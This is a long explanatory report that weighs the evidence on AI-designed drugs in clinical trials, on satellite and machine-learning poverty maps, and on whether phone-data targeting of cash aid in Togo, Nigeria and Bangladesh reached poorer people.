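In January 2020 the British company Exscientia and its Japanese partner Sumitomo Dainippon Pharma announced that DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder, was entering human trials. Exploratory research had taken less than 12 months instead of the usual four and a half years, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026). Broader promises from the field's early years included much shorter development, fewer failures, and cures for cancer, dementia and even ageing, according to Scientific Computing World.

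The heads of AI companies have gone further. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten, including the elimination of most cancer. He was counting from the arrival of very powerful AI, which he thought could arrive as early as 2026. In April 2025 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told the American television programme *60 Minutes* that the end of all disease might be within reach in about a decade. People also use such claims in arguments about how fast to develop AI.

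Hassabis also runs Isomorphic Labs, a drug company spun out of DeepMind, and has made a narrower promise about it that is easier to check. He expected the company to have AI-designed drugs in trials by the end of 2025, but in January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026. The company raised $2.1 billion in May. By the end of July, it had not named a drug candidate or announced a trial.

### From target to approved drug

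Drug discovery usually starts with a target, a molecule in the body (most often a protein) whose activity a drug could change. Chemists look for a compound that acts on the target, then adjust it until it is potent, reaches the right tissue and seems safe in animals. Three phases of human trials follow. The trial figures below come from the FDA, as reported by AIAIAI.FYI.

| Step | Main question | Usual length | Share that move on |
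|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Is there a compound worth testing in people? | About 4.5 years | |
| Phase 1 (20 to 100 people) | Is it safe, and at what dose? | Several months | About 70% |
| Phase 2 (up to several hundred patients) | Does it seem to work? | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| Phase 3 (300 to 3,000 patients) | Does it beat the alternative, and is it safe at scale? | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% |

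Companies have mostly used AI for discovery, where it can suggest targets from genetic data, generate compounds and predict how they will behave. This can save only a limited amount of time because trials take longer than discovery. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an estimate that the three phases of cancer trials take 10.8 years on average. Adding 4.5 years of discovery brings the total to 15.3 years. Halving the discovery time would reduce that to about 13 years, a saving of 15%, and eliminating it entirely would save 29%.

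Fewer failures would help more. At the FDA's rates, about six of every 100 drugs that enter phase 1 get through phase 3. If 87% of drugs passed phase 1 instead of 70%, about eight would get through. If the phase 1 rate stayed at 70% but the phase 2 rate doubled, about 13 would.

### Three early drugs that companies dropped

DSP-1181 never reached a patient trial large enough to show whether it worked. In January 2022 Sumitomo disclosed that it had abandoned DSP-1181 after phase 1 because the drug had not met the study's criteria. Exscientia had used AI to design the molecule, but the target, a serotonin receptor, was already well known. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* notes that the drug had looked safe, and that companies also drop drugs for commercial reasons. The case is therefore weak evidence against the design, but patients did not benefit from the years saved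 in discovery.

AI's main contribution to BEN-2293, an eczema ointment, was identifying its target. BenevolentAI, a London company, found the target with a knowledge graph, a large network of recorded links between genes, diseases and drugs. In a 28-day trial with 91 adults, the ointment met its safety goal but failed to reduce itch or inflammation as planned. The company announced the result in April 2023 and soon afterwards said it would cut up to 180 jobs. Verge Genomics used AI to find a drug for the nerve disease ALS, and that drug failed in a similar way. In an early trial, a blood marker of nerve damage rose when it should have fallen. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) lists the drug among the field's setbacks.

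The founders of Recursion, an American company, selected an existing compound, REC-994, rather than designing a new one. They chose it by having software analyse microscope images of cells treated with many different drugs. They hoped it would treat cerebral cavernous malformations, which are clusters of abnormal blood vessels in the brain. In the phase 2 trial, these clusters shrank in 50% of patients on the high dose and 28% of those on placebo. Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025 despite this promising result. *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that the drug's efficacy was limited.

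### Rentosertib

Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, has the strongest claim to be an AI drug, because AI helped find both the target and the molecule. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which gradually scars the lungs. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* describes how Insilico's software identified the protein TNIK from data on patients' tissue, then generated compounds to block it. The work took about 18 months instead of the usual four to five years. Insilico says it also cost about a tenth of the usual $400 million or more, but IntuitionLabs found no independent study that confirms such savings across companies.

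The phase 2a trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025, randomly assigned 71 patients in China to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. Its main measure was safety. The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath, which normally falls as the disease progresses. It rose by 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on placebo.

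This is the best evidence so far that AI can find a new target and a drug that acts on it usefully, but each group had only about 18 patients. The plausible range for the rise on the highest dose was 10.9 to 185.9 millilitres. Only 67% of patients on that dose completed the treatment, compared with 88% on placebo. Seven patients in the trial stopped because of liver problems, and four of them were also taking nintedanib, an approved drug for the disease. Twelve weeks is too short to show whether patients live longer.

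The first patient in a phase 3 trial of rentosertib received a dose in September 2026. The trial is due to treat about 320 patients for a year at 47 centres in China, with the main results expected in October 2029. Rentosertib took 18 months to discover and entered human trials in 2021, so it will have been in trials for about eight years by then.

### Zasocitinib

Zasocitinib could reach patients much sooner. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered it, and the Japanese company Takeda now owns it. The pill blocks TYK2, a protein involved in inflammation. In two phase 3 trials, 69% to 71% of patients with moderate to severe psoriasis had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026) reports that skin cleared completely in 33% and 25% of patients on zasocitinib in the two trials, and in 3% and 4%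 of those on apremilast, an older pill.

Takeda also compared zasocitinib with Sotyktu, a pill that blocks the same protein. Zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of 35% of patients, compared with 14% for Sotyktu, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Serious adverse events were more common with zasocitinib (3%) than with apremilast (1.5%) or placebo (under 1%), according to AJMC (2026). Pharmaphorum expects the FDA's decision in mid-March 2027.

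Large randomised trials showed that these benefits to patients are real, but it is less clear how much credit AI deserves. Nimbus combined machine learning with physics-based simulations to assess more than 13,000 compounds, but the drug's target was already known. Peter Tummino, who leads research at Nimbus, told the trade publication PharmaVoice that "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use" for a compound identified in 2020. If the FDA approves zasocitinib, it will be fair to say that AI helped design a drug that works, but hard to tell whether chemists would have found one as good without it.

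### Do AI drugs fail less often?

The main evidence on success rates is a 2024 study by Jayatunga and colleagues at the Boston Consulting Group, summarised in *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*. The researchers searched the pipelines of more than 100 companies built around AI and found 75 compounds that had entered human trials since 2015. Of the 24 compounds with phase 1 results, 21 (87.5%) had succeeded. Of the ten with phase 2 results, four (40%) had succeeded, which is about the usual rate for the industry.

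With so few drugs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 97% in phase 1 and 12% to 74% in phase 2. The phase 1 result is better than the historical range of 40% to 65% that reviews of the study cite, but its plausible range includes the FDA's 70%, so AI drugs may do no better than that. In phase 2, AI drugs could be doing much worse than other drugs or twice as well.

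The label was also broad, since the 75 compounds included vaccines, existing drugs with a new use, and drugs for which AI had found only the target. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that many of the outcomes came from the companies' own disclosures, and companies may be more willing to announce successes than failures.

If the pattern is real, it may be because the two phases test different things. Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, and AI may be good at designing molecules that the body tolerates. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients, and *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* argues that AI has not yet reduced the risk that it won't. BEN-2293, which was safe but did not work, fits this explanation. Bender and colleagues, cited in the cancer review, give AI less credit for the phase 1 result. They argue that most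 AI programmes chose well-understood targets and chemistry, where safety problems were already less likely.

A newer count, presented at a cancer conference in 2026, included 117 "AI-enabled" drugs from 63 companies in human trials by December 2025. Sixty had completed phase 1 and eight had completed phase 2. A drug can complete a phase without passing it, so these figures can't be used to update the success rates. They also can't be added to the earlier counts, because the two groups of researchers defined an AI drug differently.

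We also can't learn much from these results about the AI of 2026, because a drug with phase 2 results today generally comes from discovery work that began several years ago with far weaker models. The older methods have not been proven to reduce failures as promised, and the newer ones have not yet been tested on this.

### Protein structures and a new use for an old drug

AI's clearest success in this field is DeepMind's AlphaFold, a research tool that predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does and which drugs can bind to it. Working out one shape in the laboratory can take months or years. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 predicted many shapes about as accurately as experiments, in a competition whose organisers kept the answers secret. DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute then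 released free predictions, which covered more than 200 million proteins by July 2022. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. By then, more than two million people in 190 countries had used AlphaFold, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences.

That is strong evidence of a benefit to researchers. In 2023, for example, a team that included Insilico scientists reported that they had used a predicted structure to find a compound that binds to CDK20, a protein linked to liver cancer. They found it in 30 days and had to make only seven compounds. But the compound was a starting point for chemists, and years of work remained before any patient could take it. Knowing a protein's shape can help chemists block it, but they can't learn from the shape whether blocking the protein will help patients.

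AI may also have helped save lives through a drug it did not design. In February 2020, researchers at BenevolentAI searched the company's knowledge graph for approved drugs that might treat COVID-19 and proposed baricitinib, an arthritis pill. The British RECOVERY trial later randomised 8,156 hospital patients and found that 12% of those given baricitinib died within 28 days, compared with 14% of the others. The FDA approved this use in 2022. Doctors were already trying other drugs that calm the immune system, so someone might well have tested baricitinib even without BenevolentAI's early suggestion.

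### Could the trials themselves go faster?

The calculation above assumes that trials will take as long as they do now, which Amodei disputes in his essay. He argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect a benefit. He points to the COVID-19 vaccines, which regulators authorised within a year.

He is right that a small trial can show the benefit of a very effective drug. If 70% of patients improve on a drug and 12% on placebo, as with zasocitinib, a trial with about a dozen patients in each group would usually detect the difference. But Takeda's evidence comes from nearly 3,000 patients, and safety is one good reason to test that many. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000, researchers must give the drug to about 3,000 people, however well it works. Trials also have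 to be long when a disease progresses slowly, which is why patients in the rentosertib trial will take the drug for a year.

It is too early to judge the promise to cure most diseases, because neither Amodei's deadline nor Hassabis's has passed. But at the current average pace, a cancer drug that entered its first trial today would finish phase 3 in late 2037. Hassabis's deadline is 2035, so most of the cancer cures needed to meet it would have to be in trials already or get through them much faster than drugs do now.

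## How accurately can satellites and machine learning map poverty?

To help the poorest people in a country, a government or aid agency has to know where they live. Most rely on household surveys, in which interviewers ask a sample of families what they spend or own. These surveys are expensive, and many countries rarely conduct them. From 2000 to 2010, 14 African countries conducted no survey that could produce a national poverty rate, and another 25 conducted only one, according to *Combining satellite imagery and machine learning to predict poverty* (Jean, Burke and colleagues, 2016).

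Jean and colleagues at Stanford University proposed to fill the gaps by estimating poverty from satellite images. Stefano Ermon, one of the team, thought the method could "map poverty around the world in a very low-cost way" (Stanford University, *Stanford scientists combine satellite data, machine learning to map poverty*). A year earlier, *Transfer Learning from Deep Features for Remote Sensing and Poverty Mapping* (Xie, Jean and colleagues, 2015) had described an early version as approaching the performance of survey data collected in the field. Satellites could also provide information much more often. They photograph most African homes through clear skies at least once a week, whereas a given household would take part in a national survey less than once in 1,000 years.

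### How the 2016 method works

A neural network usually needs a very large number of labelled examples. Here the labels are direct measurements from household surveys, and a typical survey covers only a few hundred places. Jean and colleagues got around this shortage by first training their network on two easier tasks.

The researchers started with a network that had already learned to sort everyday photographs into 1,000 categories, such as hamsters and weasels. Such a network can detect edges, corners and other simple shapes, which are useful for analysing almost any picture.

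They then retrained it to estimate how bright a place is at night from a daytime image of it. Both kinds of image exist for all the land on Earth, so examples were plentiful. Brightness is a rough guide to economic activity. In learning to estimate brightness, the network also learned to detect roads, towns, farmland and water without being explicitly trained to do so.

In the last step, the researchers discarded the brightness estimates and kept the list of numbers the network used to summarise each daytime image. They matched these numbers to survey results and fitted a ridge regression, a formula that estimates wealth or spending as a weighted sum of the numbers. Ridge regression penalises large weights, which makes it less likely to fit accidental patterns in a small sample. Anyone can then apply the formula to a daytime image of a place no interviewer has visited.

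Daytime images show features that vary among the poorest places, such as roofing materials and the distance to a town. Using night-time brightness alone would have been simpler, but it hardly distinguishes these places from one another because almost all of them are dark.

The researchers tested the formula on surveyed places they had not used to fit it. For household spending, it explained 55% of the variation between places in Tanzania and 37% in Malawi, with Nigeria and Uganda in between. For wealth, measured by an index of the things people own, it explained 55% to 75% in those four countries and Rwanda, which had the highest figure. An earlier study using mobile phone records had explained 62% in Rwanda.

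### What an R-squared of 0.7 means

The share of variation explained is called R-squared:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors ÷ sum of squared differences from the average).

On the R² scale, a map that gave every village the national average would score 0, and a perfect map would score 1. At an R² of 0.7, the squared errors are 30% as large as the national-average map's, so the typical error is about 55% as large (√0.3 ≈ 0.55). An R² of 0.7 therefore means a reduction in typical error of a little less than half, not 70% accuracy.

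The score also depends on how much the places differ. Telling a rich suburb from a remote village is easier than telling two poor villages apart, and a map can score well by separating only the rich places from the poor ones. When Jean and colleagues looked only at places where average spending was below twice the international poverty line, their model's R² for spending was 0.10 higher than that of night-time lights, an improvement of 81%. Those two figures imply that the model's R² was about 0.22, compared with at least 0.44 for all the places.

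None of these scores measures accuracy for individual households. The surveys give every household in a village the same coordinates to protect privacy, so Jean and colleagues could not test whether their method could tell neighbours apart. Suppose half of the variation in household wealth is between villages and half is within them. A perfect map of village averages would then explain 50% of the total variation, and a map with an R² of 0.7 would explain 35%.

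Many researchers calculate R² as a squared correlation. The World Bank's *Can machine learning help us create a better poverty map?* points out that this score doesn't change when a model systematically overestimates or underestimates poverty. If a map overstated every village's wealth by 20 points, its squared correlation would stay the same. The AUROC of a medical model has the same weakness.

### Maps of many countries, and tests against censuses

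*Using publicly available satellite imagery and deep learning to understand economic well-being* (Yeh, Perez and colleagues, 2020) covered 19,669 villages in 23 African countries. The researchers trained their network directly on survey data and gave it both daytime and night-time images. In countries left out of the training, it explained 70% of the variation in village wealth on average, and never less than 50%. The average rose to 83% for whole districts, because errors in different villages partly cancel out.

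A much simpler method, which estimated each place's wealth from that of surveyed places with similar night-time lights, was nearly as accurate. Much of these maps' accuracy therefore comes from information that needs little AI to extract.

The Relative Wealth Index, by Chi and colleagues, is free for anyone to use and covers 135 low- and middle-income countries in squares 2.4 kilometres across. It combines satellite images and topographic maps with data on mobile phone networks and Facebook connections. It can compare places only within the same country, according to *Strengths and limitations of relative wealth indices derived from big data*. It can show that one district is poorer than another, but not how many people in either are below the poverty line.

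Estimates of wealth are also an imperfect guide to what people can afford. In the few countries where Yeh and colleagues had data on both wealth and spending, wealth explained only half of the variation in spending. Tennant, Ru and colleagues note in *Microlevel structural poverty estimates for southern and eastern Africa* that satellite methods have predicted relative wealth more successfully than poverty defined by consumption.

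A model trained in one country can fail in another. Development Asia's *How AI and Satellites are Transforming Poverty Analysis* describes one that explained up to 52% of the variation in poverty rates in Indonesia but performed poorly in the Maldives. The highest poverty rate in the Maldives was below the Indonesian median, so the model had been trained on a much poorer range of places.

A census provides a stricter test than a survey because it covers nearly everyone. Merfeld, Dang and Newhouse (2025), in *Improving Estimates of Mean Welfare and Uncertainty in Developing Countries*, used census data from Burkina Faso, Madagascar, Malawi, Mozambique, Sri Lanka, Tanzania and Vietnam. For each country, they drew 100 simulated surveys from the census, combined each with public satellite data, estimated the wealth of small areas and compared the estimates with the full census. The best machine-learning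 method's estimates had an average correlation of 0.885 with the census, compared with 0.829 for a standard statistical method. This improvement is modest and applies to administrative areas that each contain many villages.

The World Bank's test in Mexico was less encouraging. Its researchers treated a very large household survey as a census and drew 500 samples from it. Machine learning did about as well as the traditional methods with census data about each municipality, but not with only public geographic data. The findings may differ partly because Merfeld and colleagues fitted their models to much smaller areas and then combined the results, while the Mexican models used averages for whole municipalities.

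### Why poor villages look richer than they are

A model that minimises squared error will usually produce estimates that are closer to the average than the true values are. If its errors have no other pattern, then for places whose true wealth is y,

average estimate = overall average + R² × (y − overall average).

On a map with an R² of 0.7, villages that are 20 points poorer than average will appear only 14 points poorer. The map also makes rich places look poorer than they are.

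Ru, Tennant and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial heterogeneity in machine learning-based poverty mapping*, studied East Africa and found that models overestimated living standards in places that were poor, rural or dependent on a single economic sector. The models underestimated living standards in places that were richer, urban or more economically diverse. Methods that account for location improved overall accuracy but made little difference where the models did worst.

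*Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps* (Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock, 2023) also found that estimates were too high in rural areas and too low in urban ones, in ten countries including India, Kenya, Mexico and the United States. The maps' rankings of places were biased too. If every estimate had shrunk by the same proportion, the rankings would have stayed correct, and an agency could still have found the poorest tenth. But where poverty was mostly rural, the maps tended to rank rural areas as too rich compared with urban ones, and where many of the poor lived in cities, they tended to rank rural areas as too poor.

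Much of the maps' accuracy seems to come from distinguishing urban areas from rural ones. Across whole countries, the correlation between the estimated and true rankings was between 0.71 and 0.83. It ranged from 0.40 to 0.82 within rural areas alone, and from 0.51 to 0.74 within urban areas. An agency that works only in villages should therefore expect lower accuracy than the national figure. Yeh and colleagues found that their model could distinguish wealth levels within rural areas, but it was better at separating rich places from poor ones than at separating poor places from nearly poor ones.

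More training data from remote places might help. Survey organisers usually choose villages in proportion to their population, so thinly populated areas contribute few examples. In the census test by Merfeld and colleagues, the best method's error ranges for wealth contained the true figure 92% of the time in areas included in the simulated surveys, but only 83% of the time in other areas.

### Changes over time

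Frequent images are useful for tracking poverty only if a model can detect change, and Jean and colleagues could not test this in 2016. When Yeh and colleagues tested it, their model explained 15% to 17% of the change in village wealth between surveys, compared with 70% of the differences between villages. Night-time lights, which had worked well for comparing places, explained less than 1% of the change.

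Limitations in the surveys partly explain this. The average change in wealth was only 0.08 standard deviations, which errors in the two surveys could easily hide. Most of the surveys also visited different villages each time, so the researchers had to compare each village with the nearest one from an earlier round. Results improved when they used a smaller set of surveys that returned to the same households and measured changes in individual possessions directly. The model then explained 35% of the variation in these changes across villages and up to 50% across districts. That might be enough to follow a region's progress over several years, but it is a weak basis for deciding which villages a recent drought has made poorer.

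### How wrong can a single estimate be?

Most poverty maps give one number for each place. Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Point Predictions*, calculated how far such numbers could be from the survey results. They trained a model on satellite images and surveys from about 70,000 neighbourhoods and villages in 38 African countries. Its R² was 0.75, near the top of the 0.56 to 0.76 range in eight recent papers.

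The model produced a range as well as a best estimate for each place. To make the ranges reliable, the researchers set aside some surveyed places, measured how far the true values fell outside the model's ranges, and widened all the ranges enough to capture 90% of those values. This technique, called conformal prediction, guarantees the 90% rate on average across places, but not for any particular village or group of villages. The guarantee depends on the set-aside places resembling those where people will use the map.

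On a wealth scale from 0 to 100, the median range was 28.7 points wide. For an average place, that range would run from about 18, where households have basic floors and few durable possessions, to 47, where they have televisions and refrigerators. A range of that width contains 40% of all the places in the data.

The researchers also tested how well the model could identify places below a poverty line of 20 points. They compared using the best estimate alone with two methods that leave a place unclassified when its range crosses the line.

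| Method | Poor places put above the line | Other places put below the line | Places classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate only | 20.1% | 13.3% | 100% |
| Standard 95% ranges | 0.9% | 0.0% | 34.0% |
| Ranges adjusted for this poverty line | 5.0% | 5.0% | 69.3% |

The best estimates had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 87%, in the terms used for medical tests. Shrinkage towards the average helps explain why they missed so many poor places. The formula above gives places exactly on the line an average estimate of about 23.

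The adjusted ranges reduced both kinds of error to 5%, but 31% of places still needed a survey. In simulations of aid programmes in 17 countries, a similar method that sent interviewers only to the unclear places left more money for eligible places than surveying everywhere did.

Some of the apparent error comes from the surveys rather than the maps. Survey organisers shift the published location of each village, often by several kilometres, to protect people's privacy. Yeh and colleagues also compared survey figures and satellite estimates with censuses in eight countries, and found that the survey figures were only slightly closer to the census at the district level. The maps may therefore be somewhat more accurate than their scores suggest, but someone using them to choose between two villages cannot tell how much of the error range comes from the surveys.

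### Should people be able to see how a map works?

In December 2025 Gary Watmough and colleagues called for poverty maps that communities and officials can understand and question, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Using Earth Observation and Machine Learning for poverty mapping*. They favour models built on recognisable features, such as roads, building materials, crop health and access to services, over networks that learn patterns from raw images. If a map labels a village as rich because it is near a good road, local people can point out that they have no vehicles, but they could not easily challenge a label based on several thousand unexplained numbers.

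Merfeld and colleagues found little sign, for small administrative areas, of the usual objection that simpler inputs make a map less accurate. They used recognisable inputs such as land cover, population and night-time lights, and adding a large set of unexplained image features did not meaningfully improve accuracy. Their best method still combined the inputs in a complicated way, so its results would be only partly transparent. Recognisable features can also be harder to use across many countries, because choosing them often requires local knowledge.

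### The maps still need surveys

Researchers have partly kept the promise of 2016. Free maps now cover most of the developing world and show broad differences in wealth reasonably well. Pettersson and colleagues have published a map of all the populated parts of Africa, with error ranges. But the low cost of these maps does not include the surveys that researchers use to train the models and check the results. Pettersson and colleagues recommend conducting a small survey in each region shortly before an agency uses their method there, and repeating it as conditions change.

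Many of the maps depend on the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), which the United States largely funded. The programme had carried out more than 450 surveys in over 90 countries since 1984. The US government ended it in January 2025, cancelling a contract worth about $237 million that was meant to run until 2029. This affected about 60 planned surveys, including work under way in 25 countries, according to Abdel Ghany's *Written evidence* to the British Parliament (2026).

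In *When health data go dark*, Khaki, Molenaar and colleagues (2025) described the survey data at risk that spring. Interviewers in Malawi, Nigeria, Zambia and Zimbabwe had finished collecting data, but the programme had not yet released the full results. The Democratic Republic of the Congo was waiting for the complete data from its first national survey in ten years. In Ethiopia, interviewers were still working when the cut came.

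Some of the work has since resumed. The Gates Foundation provided $39 million in emergency funding in July 2025 and Bloomberg Philanthropies added $4 million, which together amount to less than a fifth of the cancelled contract. Fabic reported in *The Current Status of The Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026) that the programme had released data from six surveys in six months, that another 15 were under way and that its archive remained open. Fabic works for ICF, the contractor that runs the programme, and is more optimistic than Abdel Ghany, who notes that training, technical support and research on survey methods have stopped.

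If the surveys stop, researchers will still have existing maps and new satellite images, but they would have fewer new measurements to test whether a model trained on villages in 2015 still works in 2030. ICF hopes to reduce the cost of surveys, partly by using statistical estimates for small areas so that each survey has less to cover. The Gates grant ends in June 2028, and a United Nations task force reportedly plans to publish proposals for a longer-term solution in March 2027.

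## Has aid reached poorer people because of these methods?

A poverty map helps poor people only if an agency uses it to pay someone it would otherwise have missed. The main place to look for this benefit is in cash programmes, which reached 1.36 billion people in 2020, according to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026). Many people in poorer countries work informally or grow their own food, so governments can seldom check their incomes and instead choose recipients by indirect signs of poverty.

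| Method | How it chooses | Typical mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Pays everyone in the poorest areas | Misses poor people in richer areas and pays better-off people in poor ones |
| Scored questionnaire (proxy means test) | Estimates a household's spending from facts such as its size, roof and possessions | Misses families whose possessions make them look richer than they are |
| Community ranking | Asks residents to agree on who is poorest | May favour the well connected, or reflect needs other than low spending |
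| Phone records | Estimates spending from patterns of calls, texts and mobile data | Misses people without phones and poor people who use phones as richer people do |

An exclusion error leaves out someone who should have been in the programme, and an inclusion error pays someone who should not. Researchers usually report them as rates:

exclusion error = poor people left out ÷ all poor people

inclusion error = recipients who are not poor ÷ all recipients.

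In the terms used for medical tests, the share of poor people a programme misses is one minus sensitivity, and the share of its recipients who are not poor is one minus positive predictive value. The two rates are equal when a programme pays as many people as there are poor people, because for every poor person it misses, it pays someone who is not poor.

### Togo's Novissi programme

In April 2020 the government of Togo began sending money to people who had lost work in the pandemic lockdown. It had no register of poor households, and its last census, in 2011, had not recorded wealth. Officials therefore started the programme, Novissi, with informal workers around the capital, Lomé, whom they identified from the occupations listed in the voter register. People applied for the money and received it by phone.

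That rule favoured the city, but most of the poorest Togolese live in the countryside. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes how the government set out to reach them with GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people, and the paper's own researchers. The team first used satellite-based wealth estimates to find the poorest 100 of Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative areas. In September 2020, interviewers telephoned people in those cantons and completed 8,915 usable interviews about possessions and living conditions. The researchers turned the answers into a poverty score and trained a model to predict it from each person's phone records, including where they made calls and how they used mobile data. They then applied the model to the other subscribers. Those it placed in the poorest 29%,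 with estimated spending below $1.25 a day, could receive payments.

This part of Novissi paid 138,589 people between November 2020 and August 2021, according to *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2023). Women received about $15.50 a month and men $13. Novissi as a whole reached roughly 820,000 people, according to *Using machine learning and mobile phone data to improve the speed*, published by the research network J-PAL, so about one recipient in six was selected using the phone model.

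The researchers compared the model with other ways of finding the poorest 29%, both in the rural programme and in an imaginary national one.

| Method | Exclusion errors, rural programme | Exclusion errors, national simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records with machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Informal workers, as in Lomé | 78% | 76% |
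| Poorest occupation | 59% | 48% |
| Index of possessions | 70% | 46% |
| Ten-question scorecard | no data | 40% |
| Full scored questionnaire | no data | 37% |
| Lottery | 70% | 71% |

In the paper's headline result, targeting by phone records produced 4% to 21% fewer exclusion errors than the geographic options the government had considered. The range covers the rural programme, where the reduction was 13% compared with targeting by prefecture and 21% compared with targeting by canton, and a national simulation, where the reductions were smaller. Phone records produced 9% to 35% more exclusion errors than methods that need a register of every household. Togo had no such register and could not have built one in the middle of the pandemic, so the geographic options are the fairer comparison.

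Even so, the model missed more than half of the poorest phone users. The telephone interviews were too short to measure spending, so the researchers had to check the rural results against the poverty score, which explains only 48% of the variation in spending across Togo. All the methods looked more accurate against that score than against spending itself, so the true share missed is probably somewhat higher. The model's advantage over geographic targeting also depended on recent data. When the model and phone records were about 18 months old, the share of recipients who were truly among the poorest fell by 10% to 14%, nearly as much as using phone records instead of geography had raised it.

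### People without phones

The error rates above cover only people with phones. In a survey from 2018 and 2019, 71% of rural men owned a phone but only 33% of rural women did. Some people without a phone could still apply, since 77% of rural households had at least one. Several people could register on the same handset with separate SIM cards. Households that gave interviewers no phone number spent $1.75 per person a day, compared with $2.56 for the rest, so the people hardest to reach were often poorer. Aiken and colleagues found that the model did not wrongly exclude women more often than men, but they could test this only in households with phone records.

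Many people with phones also missed out, and a more accurate model would not have helped them. Only about 40% of voters in the eligible cantons tried to register in the first two months, and 28% of those who tried never succeeded. The average registration took four attempts.

### Choosing places in Nigeria and Zambia

Nigeria's government also lacked a national register when the pandemic began and asked for help choosing where to send aid. In *Geographic microtargeting of social assistance with high-resolution poverty maps*, Smythe and Blumenstock (2022) simulated a programme that would pay everyone in the poorest wards, Nigeria's smallest administrative areas. They compared two ways of finding these wards: a 2018 national household survey, which had visited only 13.8% of all wards, and a satellite-based map, which covered every ward.

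If the government paid 7.3 million people, 92% of them would be poor using the map to target aid, compared with 79% using the survey and estimates for the wards that interviewers had not visited. The map would therefore direct payments to almost a million more poor people. Exclusion errors would fall by only 1.4%, because either method would leave out more than 66 million poor Nigerians. The map did better because of its coverage, and the survey did just as well in the wards that interviewers had visited.

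The government did use the maps, but for a smaller programme. In January 2021 it began making payments in poor urban areas, eventually reaching 1 million recipients. Smythe and Blumenstock write in their abstract that the approach helped distribute benefits to "millions of the extreme poor", which is hard to reconcile with that total. The 92% figure comes from the simulation, and nobody surveyed the actual recipients for the study.

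The evidence from Zambia also comes from a simulation. *Multimodal poverty mapping and geographic transfer allocation* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared a new poverty map with data on people already receiving aid, and found that the aid matched poverty only weakly. Moving it to the most deprived areas would reduce the severity of poverty 30% more than current practice does. The researchers warn that aiming only to reduce severity would skew aid towards some places based on uncertain estimates, and they propose rules that spread it more evenly.

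### When a cheaper, less accurate method wins

*Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct comparison of people-based methods. It covers Cox's Bazar, a district of Bangladesh that hosts many Rohingya refugees, where GiveDirectly and the government gave 22,000 local households about $300 each in 2023. The aim was to find the poorest 21% of households. Interviewers listed about 106,000 households in 201 villages and measured the spending of 5,006 of them in detail. Residents of 180 neighbourhoods met to agree on who was poorest, and phone companies supplied data for the households that consented.

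| Method | Poorest households found | Exclusion errors | Cost of screening one more household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored questionnaire | 52% | 48% | $1.25 |
| Phone records | 32% | 68% | Almost nothing |
| Community ranking | 26% | 74% | $2.33 |
| Lottery | 21% | 79% | Not given |

Phone records did worse here than in Togo, partly because the households were more alike. Community ranking may have scored low partly because residents chose more widows and widowers than the other methods did, and a measure based on spending does not count widowhood as need. In a later survey, people were 35 percentage points more likely to call the community process fair than the phone-based one. However, the researchers had not assigned the methods at random, and they had told people almost nothing about how phone selection worked.

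A hypothetical programme has $5 million, screens 100,000 households and pays 21,000 of them. Selecting them by questionnaire costs $177,900, including the detailed survey needed to set up the scoring, and leaves $229 for each recipient. Phone selection costs $46,600 and leaves $236. With the questionnaire, the programme pays 10,920 of the 21,000 poorest households, who receive about $2.5 million in total. With phone selection, it pays 6,720 of them, who receive only about $1.6 million even though each payment is $7 larger.

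To compare the benefits, the researchers assumed that an extra dollar is worth 1 ÷ c³ to someone who spends c dollars a day, so it does eight times as much good for a person who spends half as much. Choosing recipients by questionnaire achieved 58.5% of the benefit of perfect selection, compared with 45.1% for phone records and 32.6% for a lottery. GiveDirectly had used phone records for its $300 payments, so by this measure a questionnaire would have done more good.

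In Togo the result was reversed, with phone selection achieving 68.1% of the possible benefit and the questionnaire 65.7%. The budget was roughly the same, but screening 207,000 households by questionnaire, at $4 each, would have left $78 per recipient, compared with $82 under phone selection. But the Togo calculation leaves out households without usable phone records, which makes phone selection look better than it was. The Bangladesh calculation included those households and ranked them last for aid.

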